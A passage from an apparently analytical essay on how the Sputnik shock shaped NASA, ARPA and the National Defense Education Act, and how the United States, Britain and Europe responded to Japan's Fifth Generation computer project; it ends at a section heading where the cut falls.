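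If Michael is right, a non-catastrophic shock can open a policy window without frightening most of the public. Politicians may only need to believe that voters are frightened, or see an advantage in saying so. This helps premise 1, because mass panic is rare, but it also means that those who interpret the event greatly influence the response. The historian Walter McDougall thinks Americans responded badly. Begley's *The Real Sputnik Story* quotes him rejecting the popular idea that the country needs "another Sputnik", which he thinks would mean another "ill-conceived spasmodic reaction" to a humiliation that posed no immediate threat.

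### How NACA became NASA

On 30 December 1957 Killian told Eisenhower that many scientists had "deeply felt convictions" against letting the Pentagon run the space programme. They feared that military needs would limit research and that other countries would regard everything Americans did in space as military. Killian suggested that the Pentagon could run a central space laboratory with a broad charter, rather like the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, or that NACA could expand into space.

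A panel of the science advisory committee considered the question in February. S. Paul Johnston, a participant, compared four options. He thought a new agency would take too long to set up. The Atomic Energy Commission had support in Congress but no experience of space. ARPA could start with little new legislation, but military secrecy might hamper international science. Extending NACA's work into space seemed to Johnston "a logical evolutionary step".

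NACA did not press its case very boldly. In January its director, Hugh Dryden, had proposed dividing the space programme among NACA, the Pentagon, the National Academy of Sciences and the National Science Foundation. *Response to Sputnik* calls this plan a "hodgepodge" that "courted everyone and satisfied no one". Many scientists also doubted that NACA could manage a large programme, because it did most of its research in its own laboratories. But it was available and civilian. On 5 March Killian and two other advisers recommended a strengthened and renamed NACA, and Eisenhower agreed the same day.

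*Response to Sputnik* gives several reasons for choosing a civilian space agency. Most decision-makers thought an open programme would best demonstrate American leadership, while a secret one would look like a threat to peace. Eisenhower distrusted the growing power of the military and its suppliers, and was tired of quarrels between the services. Scientists hoped a space programme would revive federal spending on research. Most of these reasons predated Sputnik, so although the shock created the demand for a space agency, existing preferences largely determined what kind of agency it would be.

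Congress then had to decide what civilians would control. The administration's bill let the new agency direct American aeronautics and space research except for work "peculiar to or primarily associated with weapons systems or military operations". On that work, the agency "may act in cooperation with, or on behalf of" the Pentagon. Roy Johnson, ARPA's first director, feared that this wording would give civilians a veto. He told the House committee that if the military wanted to put a man in space, it should not have to justify the project to a civilian agency. He added that he and his chief scientist had first seen the bill 24 hours before it went to Congress.

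His testimony angered the White House but changed the law. The final Act made the Pentagon responsible for work associated mainly with weapons, military operations or national defence, explicitly including the research that work required. NASA received the civilian programme, and the military kept the right to explore space for its own purposes.

A second dispute was over control at the top. Eisenhower favoured the House version of the bill, which gave NASA's head a fairly weak seventeen-member advisory committee. The Senate wanted a strong seven-member policy board, which Eisenhower objected would usurp presidential authority. On 7 July Lyndon Johnson met him at the White House and suggested that the president chair the board himself, and Eisenhower accepted. Congress passed the Act nine days later, naming the board the National Aeronautics and Space Council.

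NASA opened with three large research centres, in Virginia, Ohio and California, and two test ranges, all inherited from NACA. Of its 8,240 employees, 8,000 came from NACA. On opening day, Eisenhower transferred the Pentagon's non-military space projects and their funds to NASA, which brought its budget to about $340 million. Its biggest acquisitions came later, when the administration decided in late 1959 to give it the Saturn, a very large rocket that ARPA had started, and von Braun's Army team.

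### NASA and the three tests

NASA easily passes the timing test. Eisenhower first mentioned a civilian space agency in public less than six weeks after Sputnik 1, and the Act creating NASA became law within ten months of the launch.

NASA addressed only part of what Sputnik revealed. Sputnik showed that Soviet rockets could probably carry warheads to American cities, and that the Soviet Union could beat the United States to a spectacular achievement. A civilian agency that launched scientific satellites in public was a good way to compete for such achievements, but it did little about the missile threat, which the Pentagon addressed separately by speeding up the Atlas, Titan and Polaris missiles.

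Without Sputnik, the United States would still have had satellites, a group of rocket engineers and NACA's laboratories. But Eisenhower saw little need for expensive space projects, Congress had not been asking for a space agency, and NACA's future was doubtful. It is hard to see who would have pushed through a single civilian agency by 1958, let alone given it more than three times the money NACA had been receiving. NACA might have moved gradually into space research, as Dryden's cautious plan suggests, while the armed services kept the rockets.

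So the weaker form of premise 2 holds for NASA. Nearly all of NASA's first staff and laboratories came from older institutions, but Sputnik explains why Congress combined them with the military's space projects, and why it did so then. The older institutions matter to anyone hoping to repeat the success, since Congress could build NASA within a year largely because 8,000 suitable people already worked for the government.

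### The Pentagon's new agency

McElroy, a former business executive new to government, became Secretary of Defense five days after Sputnik 1. The Army and the Air Force each claimed space, while the Navy, which had little chance of winning it outright, proposed a joint organisation. McElroy did not want to choose between them. On 6 November he asked his department's lawyer whether he could create a unit under his own authority to control work on satellites and missile defence, and the lawyer said he could.

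The services fought the idea. The Joint Chiefs of Staff formally objected, and the Secretary of the Air Force argued that McElroy lacked the legal power to set up such an agency. In December the Air Force tried to get ahead of McElroy by creating its own space directorate, but he forced the service to withdraw it. Eisenhower, who had complained for years about waste and rivalry between the services, supported McElroy in his State of the Union message on 9 January.

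Carl Vinson, chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, also objected, largely because McElroy had asked the Appropriations Committee for money without going to Vinson's committee first. ARPA's future looked so uncertain that one senior official took a job there only after the Pentagon's budget chief promised him another "if the Agency went up in blue smoke". McElroy created ARPA by an internal order. The law that Congress passed five days later authorised him to do advanced research but did not mention ARPA, and it allowed him to run general space projects for only one year.

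The timing supports Sputnik as a cause of ARPA as clearly as it does for NASA. The Riehlman Committee had proposed something similar to ARPA in 1954, but no Secretary of Defense had acted on it, and McElroy began his own plan within weeks of Sputnik's launch.

The result of the content test depends on which problem one thinks ARPA was meant to solve. Satellites and missile defence were obvious subjects after Sputnik. But McElroy and Eisenhower also wanted to stop the three military services from building their own versions of the same thing, a problem they would have had without Sputnik. Some of ARPA's early money came from programmes the services were already running.

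Without Sputnik, ARPA would probably not have appeared in 1958. McElroy's predecessor, Charles Wilson, had dismissed satellite programmes as "scientific boondoggles" and cut research that had no direct military use. The services opposed any central research agency, and Eisenhower had not overcome their opposition before Sputnik. As with the Exxon Valdez and the Oil Pollution Act, the earlier deadlock suggests that the shock made a difference. Eisenhower might eventually have won some central control anyway. By late summer 1958 Congress had approved a Director of Defense Research and Engineering with authority over all military research, including ARPA's. But Eisenhower sought to create that post in the months after Sputnik, so its approval is weak evidence of what he could have achieved without the shock.

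### How ARPA survived the loss of space

NASA came mostly from NACA, and ARPA kept a large military space programme until late 1959. Van Atta therefore oversimplifies in *Fifty Years of Innovation and Discovery* when he says that ARPA's space work "was spun off within the first year to become NASA". ARPA had started with a budget of about half a billion dollars, and its staff drew up plans for space platforms and for military spacecraft that could manoeuvre and land.

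ARPA lost nearly all of its space work within two years. NASA took the civilian projects, the armed services took most of the military satellites, and ARPA's annual budget fell to a low of $186 million. A leading Air Force general wanted to abolish the agency, as did a senator who proposed moving all military space work to NASA. Some of ARPA's own staff thought it should close if it could no longer work on space. Roy Johnson, who cared most about the Saturn rocket, left in November 1959.

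Before leaving, he sent McElroy a paper that considered abolishing ARPA, expanding it, leaving it alone or giving it a new mission. It recommended a new mission, in which ARPA would focus on early research and let the services develop the results. An Air Force reserve officer who reviewed the agency that summer had given similar advice. He thought ARPA should stay the same size, cancel its weaker projects and quickly hand the good ones to the services, which would free money for new ideas and make the agency less of a threat.

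ARPA could follow this advice because it already had other work. In its first two years it had taken on missile defence, nuclear test detection, rocket fuels and materials science, all with some White House support. It also remained small, seldom employing more than a hundred professional staff, and paid the armed services to handle many of its contracts, which gave its old opponents a share in its work. According to *DARPA*, an anniversary history, missile defence and nuclear test detection remained ARPA's main concerns for about fifteen years.

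ARPA survived, but it had failures. The anniversary history calls Project AGILE, its research programme for the war in Vietnam, "naive, poorly managed, and rife with amateurism". In the late 1960s Congress became suspicious of military research in general, and ARPA gave up the core of its missile defence programme to the Army. In 1972 ARPA became a separate defence agency and added "Defense" to its name, becoming DARPA.

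By then the agency was paying for ARPANET, an early computer network and a forerunner of the internet. Sputnik had led to an agency with money for risky research, but the idea of connecting computers did not come from the satellite. Bolt Beranek and Newman, which worked on the network, reported that DARPA transferred it to the Defense Communications Agency in 1975.

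## The National Defense Education Act and the supply of scientists

Writers usually credit Sputnik with a third institution, the National Defense Education Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1958. Its main sponsors, the Alabama Democrats Senator Lister Hill and Representative Carl Elliott, had wanted federal money for education for years. Sputnik helped them get it, though the law differed a good deal from the earlier bills that had failed.

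### Reds, race and religion

Before 1958 the federal government paid for education only in special cases, such as agricultural colleges, trade training and schooling for veterans. By the mid-1950s the baby boom was filling classrooms, and the National Education Association, the main teachers' lobby, wanted the federal government to help pay for new school buildings and better salaries.

The Senate passed education bills in three successive Congresses, but all of them died in the House, according to the Senate's history page, as quoted by STS Infrastructures. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, blamed "Reds, race, and religion" in the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), an interview recorded 25 years after the act.

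"Reds" stood for the fear that federal money would bring federal control of schools, or even socialism. McClure thought the US Chamber of Commerce encouraged this fear mainly because its members disliked taxes. Race became an issue when Adam Clayton Powell, a Black congressman from New York, proposed antidiscrimination amendments that Southern members would not accept. Religion divided Catholics, who wanted aid for their schools, from Protestant groups that opposed it. Hill described his task as avoiding both "the Scylla of race and the Charybdis of religion", a remark quoted by Rose (2016) in *The Public Policy Roots of Women's Increasing College Degree Attainment*.

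Rose draws on two histories of the Act, by Barbara Clowse and Wayne Urban, and finds that worries about federal control went well beyond business. Some supporters of generous student aid, including Congressman George McGovern, objected to reserving it for subjects useful to defence because they saw steering students toward those subjects as a form of federal control.

### What existed in October 1957

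Elliott grew up on a poor tenant farm and arrived at the University of Alabama with $2.38 in his pocket. In WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms*, Mary Jolley, who worked for him, says he went to Congress to create scholarships. His bills had stalled, but in 1957 a House subcommittee was holding hearings on scholarships. Jolley was travelling with him for hearings, she thinks in South Dakota, when they heard about the satellite. Elliott said they had better get home quickly, because "this is our chance to do something".

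McClure had the same thought and put it in a memorandum to Hill. The Senate's history page dates the memorandum to the day of the launch, but McClure recalled that Hill read it only three or four weeks before the middle of December. He was proud of being first, though he admitted that somebody else would probably have had the idea within a week.

Hill and Elliott had a cause and some failed bills, but they still had to write the Act. Hill's staff spent several weeks asking scientific societies, engineers and language teachers what they needed. Then staff from both houses met Elliott in Montgomery, Alabama, and drafted the main provisions. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare prepared its own bill, which McClure said was similar because the department had talked to the same people.

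The department probably deserves more credit than that. The House Committee on Education and Labor's report on the bill, *National Defense Education Act of 1958* (1958), lists eight things the bill would do. Six matched the department's own proposals. The other two were student loans and research on teaching by television, radio and film. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream was full of ideas in October 1957, but nobody had combined them into a bill that the House might pass.

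### The word "defense"

McClure claimed to have invented the Act's "God-awful title". He did not believe that the purpose of education was to defend the country, but he thought the name worked: "How could you attack it?" The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits him with the idea of presenting the bill as a defence measure, but says Hill and Elliott renamed it.

The committee chose its witnesses to match, so if an opponent mentioned socialism, supporters could cite Edward Teller, the physicist best known for the hydrogen bomb. When a Republican senator asked whether some of the money would go to Catholic schools, James Murray, a Democrat, replied, "How can you live with yourself for raising that issue at this time?" and the Republican dropped the subject.

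Other supporters meant the word "defense" seriously. Since 1956, Killian had been warning about the Soviet lead in training engineers. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* argues that people who celebrate the Act as a breakthrough for school aid overlook its stated purpose of providing trained manpower for national defence. The Act's title let people who wanted more engineers vote with people who wanted federal aid to education, without either group having to persuade the other.

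The drafters also dealt with each of the old objections, as a patriotic title would probably not have been enough by itself. They prohibited federal officials from controlling any school's curriculum or staff. Private schools could borrow money for equipment, but only public schools could receive grants. Hill and Elliott had both signed the Southern Manifesto, which protested the Supreme Court's ruling that segregated schools were unconstitutional. Rose argues that they dealt with race by keeping the bill vague enough to offer aid without discrimination while leaving segregated schools as they were.

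They also left out teachers' salaries and new school buildings, the two things the education lobby had wanted most. So Sputnik gave Congress a reason to pass a narrower bill than the ones the House had rejected.

McClure remembered people "fretting in the streets", but the polls that Donald Michael collected showed a fairly calm public. According to Rose, Clowse and another historian have suggested that politicians and journalists deliberately exaggerated the Soviet threat because they saw a chance to pass an education law. Part of the bill did have public support, however. In a Gallup poll of January 1958, 77% of Americans wanted the government to set up long-term loans for college students, and 15% opposed this.

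### How scholarships became loans

The House committee's July 1958 version of the bill still included scholarships. It set aside $17.5 million a year for new awards, enough for about 23,000 students at an average of $750 each. State commissions would choose the winners by ability, and winners could study any subject. The bill also offered loans, which the committee expected to reach 83,000 students in the first year and 125,000 in each of the next three.

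Opponents in the House attacked the scholarships as wasteful and socialist, and the House removed them. McClure called this a "clever ploy" by Elliott, who had let the debate narrow to scholarships, accepted defeat and watched the rest of the bill pass easily. But if it was a ploy, Elliott gave up the scholarships he had gone to Congress to create, and WHYY describes the loans as his biggest compromise.

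Congress enlarged the loan programme as it dropped the scholarships. The committee's version would have needed at most about $60 million of federal money a year, based on the committee's figures for the average loan and the federal share. The final Act allowed $90 million by the fourth year.

### The ten titles

The U.S. *National Defense Education Act of 1958* has ten parts, called titles, most of which set spending limits for fiscal years 1959 through 1962.

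| Title | Purpose | Limit over four years |
|---|---|---|
| I | Aims, definitions and the ban on federal control | None |
| II | Loans to college students | $295 million, plus $25 million in loans to colleges |
| III | Equipment and state supervisors for science, mathematics and modern languages | $300 million |
| IV | 5,500 graduate fellowships | No fixed sum |
| V | Testing, guidance and the training of counsellors | $88 million |
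| VI | Language centres, language research and courses for language teachers | $61 million |
| VII | Research on television, radio and film in teaching | $18 million |
| VIII | Training for technicians | $60 million |
| IX | A Science Information Service to index and translate research | No fixed sum |
| X | Administration, and grants for school statistics | No fixed sum |

The fixed sums add up to about $847 million. They were ceilings, and Congress still had to vote the money each year.

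Under Title II, a student who needed help could borrow up to $1,000 a year and $5,000 in all. Colleges made the loans from funds to which they contributed at least a tenth of the money. The loans carried 3% interest, which began only after the student left college, and were repaid over ten years. Colleges were to give special consideration to able students who wanted to teach in schools or who were strong in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language. A borrower who went on to teach in a public school could have a tenth of the debt cancelled for each year of teaching, up to half the debt.

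Most of the Title III money was for laboratory equipment and other teaching materials, but not textbooks. States had to pay half the cost of each project, and the federal government paid the rest. This gave schools a reason to favour the chosen subjects even though federal officials could not tell them what to teach. A single example comes from a 1961 Senate debate, printed in the *Congressional Record*, in which a speaker described a beautiful school library without a single reference book. The school had bought extra scientific equipment instead, because the federal government would pay half.

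The Title IV fellowships lasted up to three years and paid $2,000 in the first year, rising to $2,400 in the third. Congress did not restrict them to science. It gave preference to people who wanted to teach in universities. Fellows had to join new or expanded graduate programmes, because the law also aimed to spread graduate teaching more widely across the country.

Title V paid for tests to find able pupils and for counsellors to encourage them to go to college. Title VI paid up to half the costs of centres teaching languages that the government, business or schools needed and that few American colleges offered. The centres could also teach the history, politics and economics of the places where people spoke those languages.

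### The loyalty affidavit

Title X also required everyone who received a payment or loan under the Act to swear allegiance to the United States. Recipients had to sign an affidavit stating that they neither believed in overthrowing the government by force or illegal means nor supported any organisation that did. Anyone who lied could be prosecuted.

According to McClure, a Republican staff member named Roy James suggested the requirement to impress Barry Goldwater, who was about to succeed Alexander Smith as the senior Republican on the committee. James took the idea to Smith just as the committee was finishing the bill. Hill accepted it, expecting to remove it later, but the House liked it too much for him to do so. Goldwater dismissed James anyway. McClure despised the provision and its author, so the motive he gives is only his opinion.

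Brent Maher's *Divided by Loyalty* finds that colleges generally welcomed the student aid but many people in higher education criticised the oath and affidavit. Staff from Harvard, Yale, Princeton and other universities complained to Congress that the affidavit insulted them and imitated Soviet methods. John F. Kennedy, then a senator preparing to run for president, proposed removing the requirement in 1959. McClure recalled that Hill urged Kennedy to wait a day and test support first. Kennedy insisted on an immediate vote in committee, and the full Senate sent the bill back to committee. Congress repealed the affidavit in 1962, when Kennedy was president, but kept the oath.

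### Did it produce more scientists?

The Senate's history text, reproduced by Time.Graphics, reports that the number of college students grew from 3.6 million in 1960 to 7.5 million in 1970, and adds that many could attend only because of the Act's loans. But the first baby boomers also reached college age in the middle of the decade. In *Public Law 88-665* (1964), Congress raised the limit on new federal money for the loans to $195 million for 1968. As a rough estimate, this would have helped about 325,000 students at the average loan of $600 that the House committee had assumed. Even if none of them could otherwise have gone to college, they would account for only about a twelfth of the decade's growth. Colleges also lent out money from repaid loans, so the true number may have been higher, but most of the growth must have had other causes.

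In 2005 the White House science office commissioned a review of the Act's effects on science and technology, *The National Defense Education Act of 1958*. Flattau, Bracken and colleagues (2005) used available data and historical texts to examine the Act's loans, school equipment, fellowships and guidance. They concluded that these programmes "contributed to general upward trends" and helped students from a wider range of incomes finish college, but they did not estimate how much of the growth would have happened without the Act.

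Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* calls the Act a "key, if modest" push towards wider higher education. Research spending rose at the same time. According to the article, funding for the National Science Foundation, which pays for university research, tripled right after Sputnik and had grown about twelvefold by 1968. This money meant more jobs for scientists and more support for graduate students, so a rise in doctorates after 1958 would not show that the fellowships caused it.

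*Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026) counts the people who published astronomy papers each year. The number who published in only one year rose from 197 in 1960 to 391 in 1961, then fell to 195 in 1962. The study attributes a related peak in new authors entirely to doctoral students and suggests that the peak "may reflect" the Act. The timing makes that doubtful. The first fellows started in 1959 and could hold their awards for three years, so few would have finished by 1961, and the number of fellows was still growing in 1962, after the peak had passed. A quirk in the publication records seems at least as likely an explanation.

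Rose uses historical case studies to argue that the Act and the Higher Education Act of 1965 helped women overtake men in earning bachelor's degrees, a result few people were looking for in 1958. The GI Bill had mostly helped men because it rewarded military service, whereas the new loans were open to both sexes. This mechanism is plausible, but case studies of two laws cannot separate the effect of the loans from changes in women's work and family lives over the same decades.

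The New York Academy of Sciences article *A Case for American STEM Education* claims that science and engineering enrolments stayed "virtually flat" through the 1960s and that the Moon programme relied heavily on engineers educated in Europe. If enrolments did stay flat, the Act failed at its main stated purpose, though it may still have prevented a fall.

Shirley Malcom was at a segregated Black school in Birmingham, Alabama, when Sputnik went up. She told WHYY that the change was immediate, with supplies arriving in empty laboratories and "real science being taught". She later earned a doctorate in ecology and doubts she would have become a scientist without Sputnik and the national attention that the Act represented. Her account is good evidence that equipment reached at least one school that badly needed it.

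Title III might have allowed a better test. It gave poorer states more equipment money per child under a published formula, so researchers could compare changes in science teaching between states that received more and states that received less. They would still need to account for other differences between poorer and richer states, and for whether each state could afford its half of the cost.

### Whether Congress needed Sputnik

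The Act passes the timing test, since its sponsors drafted it within a few months of the launch and the president signed it within eleven. Its content fits the shock less closely. Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union had powerful rockets, not that American schools were to blame, and a child who started physics in 1958 could do nothing about missiles for many years. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007) points out that school reform had been under discussion for most of a decade and that the professional societies were "poised to act". The societies' existing goals help explain why a defence law paid for counsellors and educational films.

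Federal education aid had failed so often in the House that the bill would probably not have passed in 1958 without Sputnik. But Congress passed two much broader education laws in 1965 without another shock like Sputnik, so some federal aid would probably have arrived by then anyway. If so, Sputnik brought that aid forward by several years.

McClure thought the Act also prepared the way for the laws of 1965 by ending opposition in principle to federal aid. His own account gives some reason to doubt this. Kennedy's education proposals failed while he was president, partly because of the old quarrel over religious schools, although McClure put more weight on Kennedy's unpopularity with senior members of Congress. The laws of 1965 also had a new justification, which McClure and a colleague, Charles Lee, helped to develop, that children in poor districts were entitled to federal help, much as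 veterans were.

### What became of the Act

The student loans lasted longest. Congress renamed them National Direct Student Loans in 1972, dropping the reference to defence, and they became Perkins Loans in 1986. Colleges lost the authority to make new ones in 2017, almost 60 years after Sputnik. By then other federal loan programmes, which began with the Higher Education Act of 1965, had become far larger. Maher treats the 1958 programme, the first federal loan scheme for college students, as the precedent for the 1965 act.

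The fellowships ended sooner than the language centres. The National Research Council's *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977) covers all the fellows. Congress moved the language centres into the Higher Education Act in 1980, where they are again under Title VI. The ban on federal control of schools also remained in law after its original section was repealed. OpenJurist's *National Defense Education Program* dates the repeal to 1970 and points to a later provision on the same subject.

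Most of what remained of the Act faded away without a formal end. A note to the current federal code, published in Counsel Stack's *20 U.S.C. § 581*, records that the Act's programmes "have not been funded for a number of years".

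## Western responses to Japan's Fifth Generation computer project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference to announce that it would develop a "fifth generation" of computers. *Introduction to the fifth generation* lists the plan alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. Unlike Sputnik, which was already in orbit when Americans heard about it, the fifth generation was only a ten-year research plan. By the end of 1984 American companies, Congress, the Pentagon, the British government and the European Community had all taken steps that writers often attribute at least partly to the plan.

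### The plan

By the usual count, the first four generations of computers ran on vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and chips with many thousands of components. MITI wanted the fifth generation to reason from stored knowledge, and its planners chose two unusual techniques to achieve this.

One technique was logic programming. An ordinary program lists the steps a computer must carry out, in order. A logic program consists of facts and rules, and the computer answers a question by looking for a proof. Given a list of people's parents and the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent, the computer can work out their grandparents without further instructions. The other technique was parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. The two seemed to suit each other because several rules often apply to the same question, and a different processor could follow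 each one.

The planners hoped for a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences a second, when a typical workstation could make about 100,000. They allowed three years for early research, four for building the parts and three for a working prototype.

MITI and a group of companies set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) in Tokyo on 14 April 1982. *Generation Gap*, a magazine article from the time, gives ICOT's budget as £330 million over ten years. ICOT's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, picked 40 scientists, all under 35, from companies and government laboratories.

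### How the alarm spread

The plan was believable because Japanese companies had overtaken American ones in memory chips within a decade. A Canadian government report, *Fifth Generation Computing* (1984), said the market for machines that process knowledge might be as large in ten years as the whole information technology market of the day, with Japan in the lead. It also said Japan had set an agenda "to which the rest of the world feels compelled to respond".

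In the United States, much of the alarm came from *The Fifth Generation*, a 1983 book by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They argued that Japan was about to dominate artificial intelligence, another technology that Americans had invented. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman 2002), a history of the Pentagon's response, traces much of the concern in Congress to this book. It also finds that Congress worried more than the Reagan administration or computer researchers did, much as Sputnik seems to have alarmed Washington more than the public. Feigenbaum had a financial interest as a founder of two AI companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, which both later won money from the Pentagon's programme.

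Others lobbied more directly. Michael Dertouzos, who ran the computer science laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled that when he learned of the plan he "got on the horn and started screaming". He wrote to the presidents of computer companies and began working with DARPA, which funded his laboratory.

Five responses are the best known.

| Response | Start | Money | Organisation |
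|---|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC) | Opened September 1983 | About $300 million over eight years | Consortium of American companies |
| National Cooperative Research Act | 1984 | None | Federal law |
| Strategic Computing Initiative | 1983 | About $1 billion by 1993 | DARPA |
| Alvey Programme | 1983 | £350 million over five years | British directorate of officials and industry staff |
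| ESPRIT | 1984 | About 1.5 billion ecus (the Community's accounting currency) in its first phase, half from industry | European Commission |

### American companies join forces

Early in 1982 William Norris, chairman of the computer maker Control Data, gathered eighteen industry leaders in Orlando, Florida, partly because of Dertouzos's warnings. They founded MCC so that rival companies could do research together on software, computer architecture, chip packaging and computer-aided design. Joining cost $150,000 at first and $1 million later, and each member then chose which research programmes to fund. For the first three years, only the companies that had funded a programme could use its patents.

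American industry and the Pentagon were already responding to Japanese competition in chips. In 1979 the Department of Defense began a six-year, $320.5 million programme to bring military chips up to commercial standards, and in 1982 forty companies founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation to fund university research. Some kind of consortium would therefore probably have formed without the Fifth Generation project, but Japan's plan probably affected MCC's timing and scope. Norris called his meeting only a few months after MITI's conference, and MCC's interests extended well beyond chips to software and architecture.

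Antitrust law was an obstacle to joint research among American competitors, because a company that wins a private suit can collect three times its losses. Harvey Newquist, whom Roland and Shiman cite, believes that IBM and AT&T stayed out of MCC because the Justice Department had recently investigated them. The National Cooperative Research Act limited damages against registered research ventures to the actual loss. More than 173 consortia had registered by 1991. Some would surely have gone ahead without the Act, since MCC opened before it existed, but the number suggests that many companies valued the protection.

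### Selling Strategic Computing

The Pentagon's response came from DARPA, itself a product of the Sputnik shock. In autumn 1981 Robert Kahn, who ran its computing office, asked for a large increase in research money. He thought that chips, computer architecture and AI were ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good researchers with too little to do. His request reached DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, just as MITI was announcing its plan. Roland and Shiman treat the timing as a coincidence.

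Cooper came to believe the Fifth Generation was not a major threat to the United States. He thought Japan mainly wanted computers to translate languages, and the technical path it had chosen did not worry him. But the project gave him what Roland and Shiman call a "potent political lever" for attracting new money.

The justification for DARPA's plan changed from draft to draft. In September 1982 Kahn cited competition with Japan, which he said planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology. By May 1983 the Soviet Union had replaced Japan as the rival. The opening summary of the final plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), names neither country and cites military need and recent technical advances. The plan asked for about $600 million over five years, with $50 million in the first year, $95 million in the second and $150 million in the third.

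Cooper also insisted on promising the armed forces specific products, because he did not think Congress would pay for better chips and software alone. The plan included a robot vehicle that could scout 50 kilometres across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. Kahn thought such research would lead to useful applications, but he did not think anyone could predict which ones or when.

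DARPA's leaders adjusted their pitch to each audience. They talked to computer researchers first about money for laboratories, then about Japan, and last about military products. Roland and Shiman conclude that the argument about Japan did the most to sell the programme in Congress, although Cooper and Kahn had less faith in it than in any other.

This fits the weaker form of premise 2, in which a plan already exists and the shock gets it adopted. Kahn would have asked for more money even without the Fifth Generation, and the Reagan administration's military build-up improved his chances. Fear of Japan helps explain why Congress agreed to such a large sum for computing.

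Frederick Brooks, who had led software development for IBM's System/360 computers, sat on a Pentagon panel that reviewed the programme's military uses. He feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that nobody was ready to solve. A new group, Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, objected to weapons that could kill without a human decision. Neither objection slowed the programme. None of the five responses to Japan was meant to limit what intelligent machines might do.

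### Britain and Europe

Japan invited Britain to join the project, and a delegation of British academics, officials and business people attended the 1981 conference. The delegates concluded that Britain would do better to copy the Japanese approach at home. In 1982 the British government appointed a committee under John Alvey, a technology director at British Telecom.

*UK response to the 'fifth generation'* (Alvey, 1983) describes the Alvey Committee as a response to the Japanese programme. The government gave Parliament a broader reason, saying that the information technology industry had asked for the committee because of "the increasing threat of overseas competition" (Hansard, 1983). The committee reported in October 1982, and the government announced its response the following April.

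Keliher (1987), in *Policy-Making in Information Technology*, asks why Margaret Thatcher's government agreed to pay rival companies to collaborate on a few chosen technologies. The government wanted the state to withdraw from markets, favoured competition and opposed picking "winners". A policy so far from its stated principles probably needed an unusual push, but it is harder to say whether the push came from Japan or from British companies that would have wanted public money anyway.

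Three government departments and industry jointly staffed the directorate that ran the programme. The programme covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and better ways for people to use computers. Hansard (1984) records that by April 1984 it had received more than 200 applications and awarded its first major contract.

The European Strategic Programme for Research and Development in Information Technology, or ESPRIT, was the Western response least connected to Japan's plan. Étienne Davignon, the European commissioner for industry, built support for it by convening the heads of twelve large electronics companies, which feared American competitors as well as Japanese ones. European governments were already studying how other countries organised computer research. A 1980 report to the French government, quoted by Roland and Shiman, admired the American "web of contracts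 and information sharing" that linked universities, research centres and companies. ESPRIT created similar links across borders. The Fifth Generation project made the case for ESPRIT more urgent, but Europe would probably have tried something similar anyway.

### What the money bought

ICOT built five working parallel machines, a programming language called KL1, and demonstration programs for legal reasoning and theorem proving. None of these was a commercial success. Ordinary computers improved so quickly that they soon outperformed ICOT's specialized hardware.

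The two techniques also combined poorly. To make logic programs run well on many processors, the researchers used languages in which the computer commits to one applicable rule and never goes back to try the others. This made the processors easier to coordinate but removed much of the automatic search for answers that had made logic programming attractive.

One assessor in *Evaluation of the FGCS Project*, part of ICOT's final review, called the institute's approach very productive given its constraints, but thought it had put too much effort into hardware and operating systems. The assessor also wrote that the original announcement "raised a lot of expectations that the project could never have satisfied". According to a 1992 New York Times article that Watkins summarises, the project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers. The IC² Institute counts only about 100 young engineers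 employed on the project, so the larger figures may include people at the member companies.

The IC² Institute puts the Fifth Generation project's total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million. The project had helped to justify Strategic Computing, which alone cost more than twice as much.

DARPA did not get the machine intelligence it had promised. It cancelled both the robot vehicle and the pilot's assistant, though the navy received two useful planning systems. Speech recognition software met or exceeded the plan's goals. Some people say a program that planned the movement of supplies in the 1991 Gulf War repaid everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. By then DARPA had turned to building faster computers for scientific calculation, and Strategic Computing had faded away without formally ending.

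Roland and Shiman think DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative probably spent its money as well as any government research programme, but they conclude that it was "a pot of money used to nourish the technology base" and never the coordinated campaign DARPA had described. DARPA commissioned their history but stopped paying for it before they had finished, so they had little reason to flatter the agency. They never got full access to its records.

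They complain that Congress never asked what the billion dollars had achieved. Britain was more careful. The National Audit Office's *The Alvey Programme for Advanced Information Technology* (1988) examined value for money while the programme was still running. The government also commissioned a full evaluation, *Evaluation of the Alvey programme for advanced information technology* (Guy et al., 1991), which was published after most of the work was over.

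Brian Oakley, who directed the Alvey programme from 1983 to 1987, credits it in *Look Back in Alvey* with better collaboration between companies and universities, a pool of skilled people, and new techniques in industry. He admits that it had not led to many commercially successful products, and partly blames years of high interest rates, which discouraged companies from investing. He may be right, but a programme's director has an obvious reason to look for causes outside it.

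Alvey had no successor on the same scale. When an MP asked in 1985 what would replace it, a minister replied that any decision would have to take account of proposals for European collaboration (Hansard, 1985). ESPRIT lasted longer by becoming part of the Framework Programme, the European Community's multi-year research plan. By 1991 the European Commission's *ESPRIT* described it as a "specific" research programme, the Community's term for one part of that plan. The ESPRIT name disappeared at the end of the 1990s, but European funding for computing research continued. MCC closed in 2000.

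### If the threat was exaggerated

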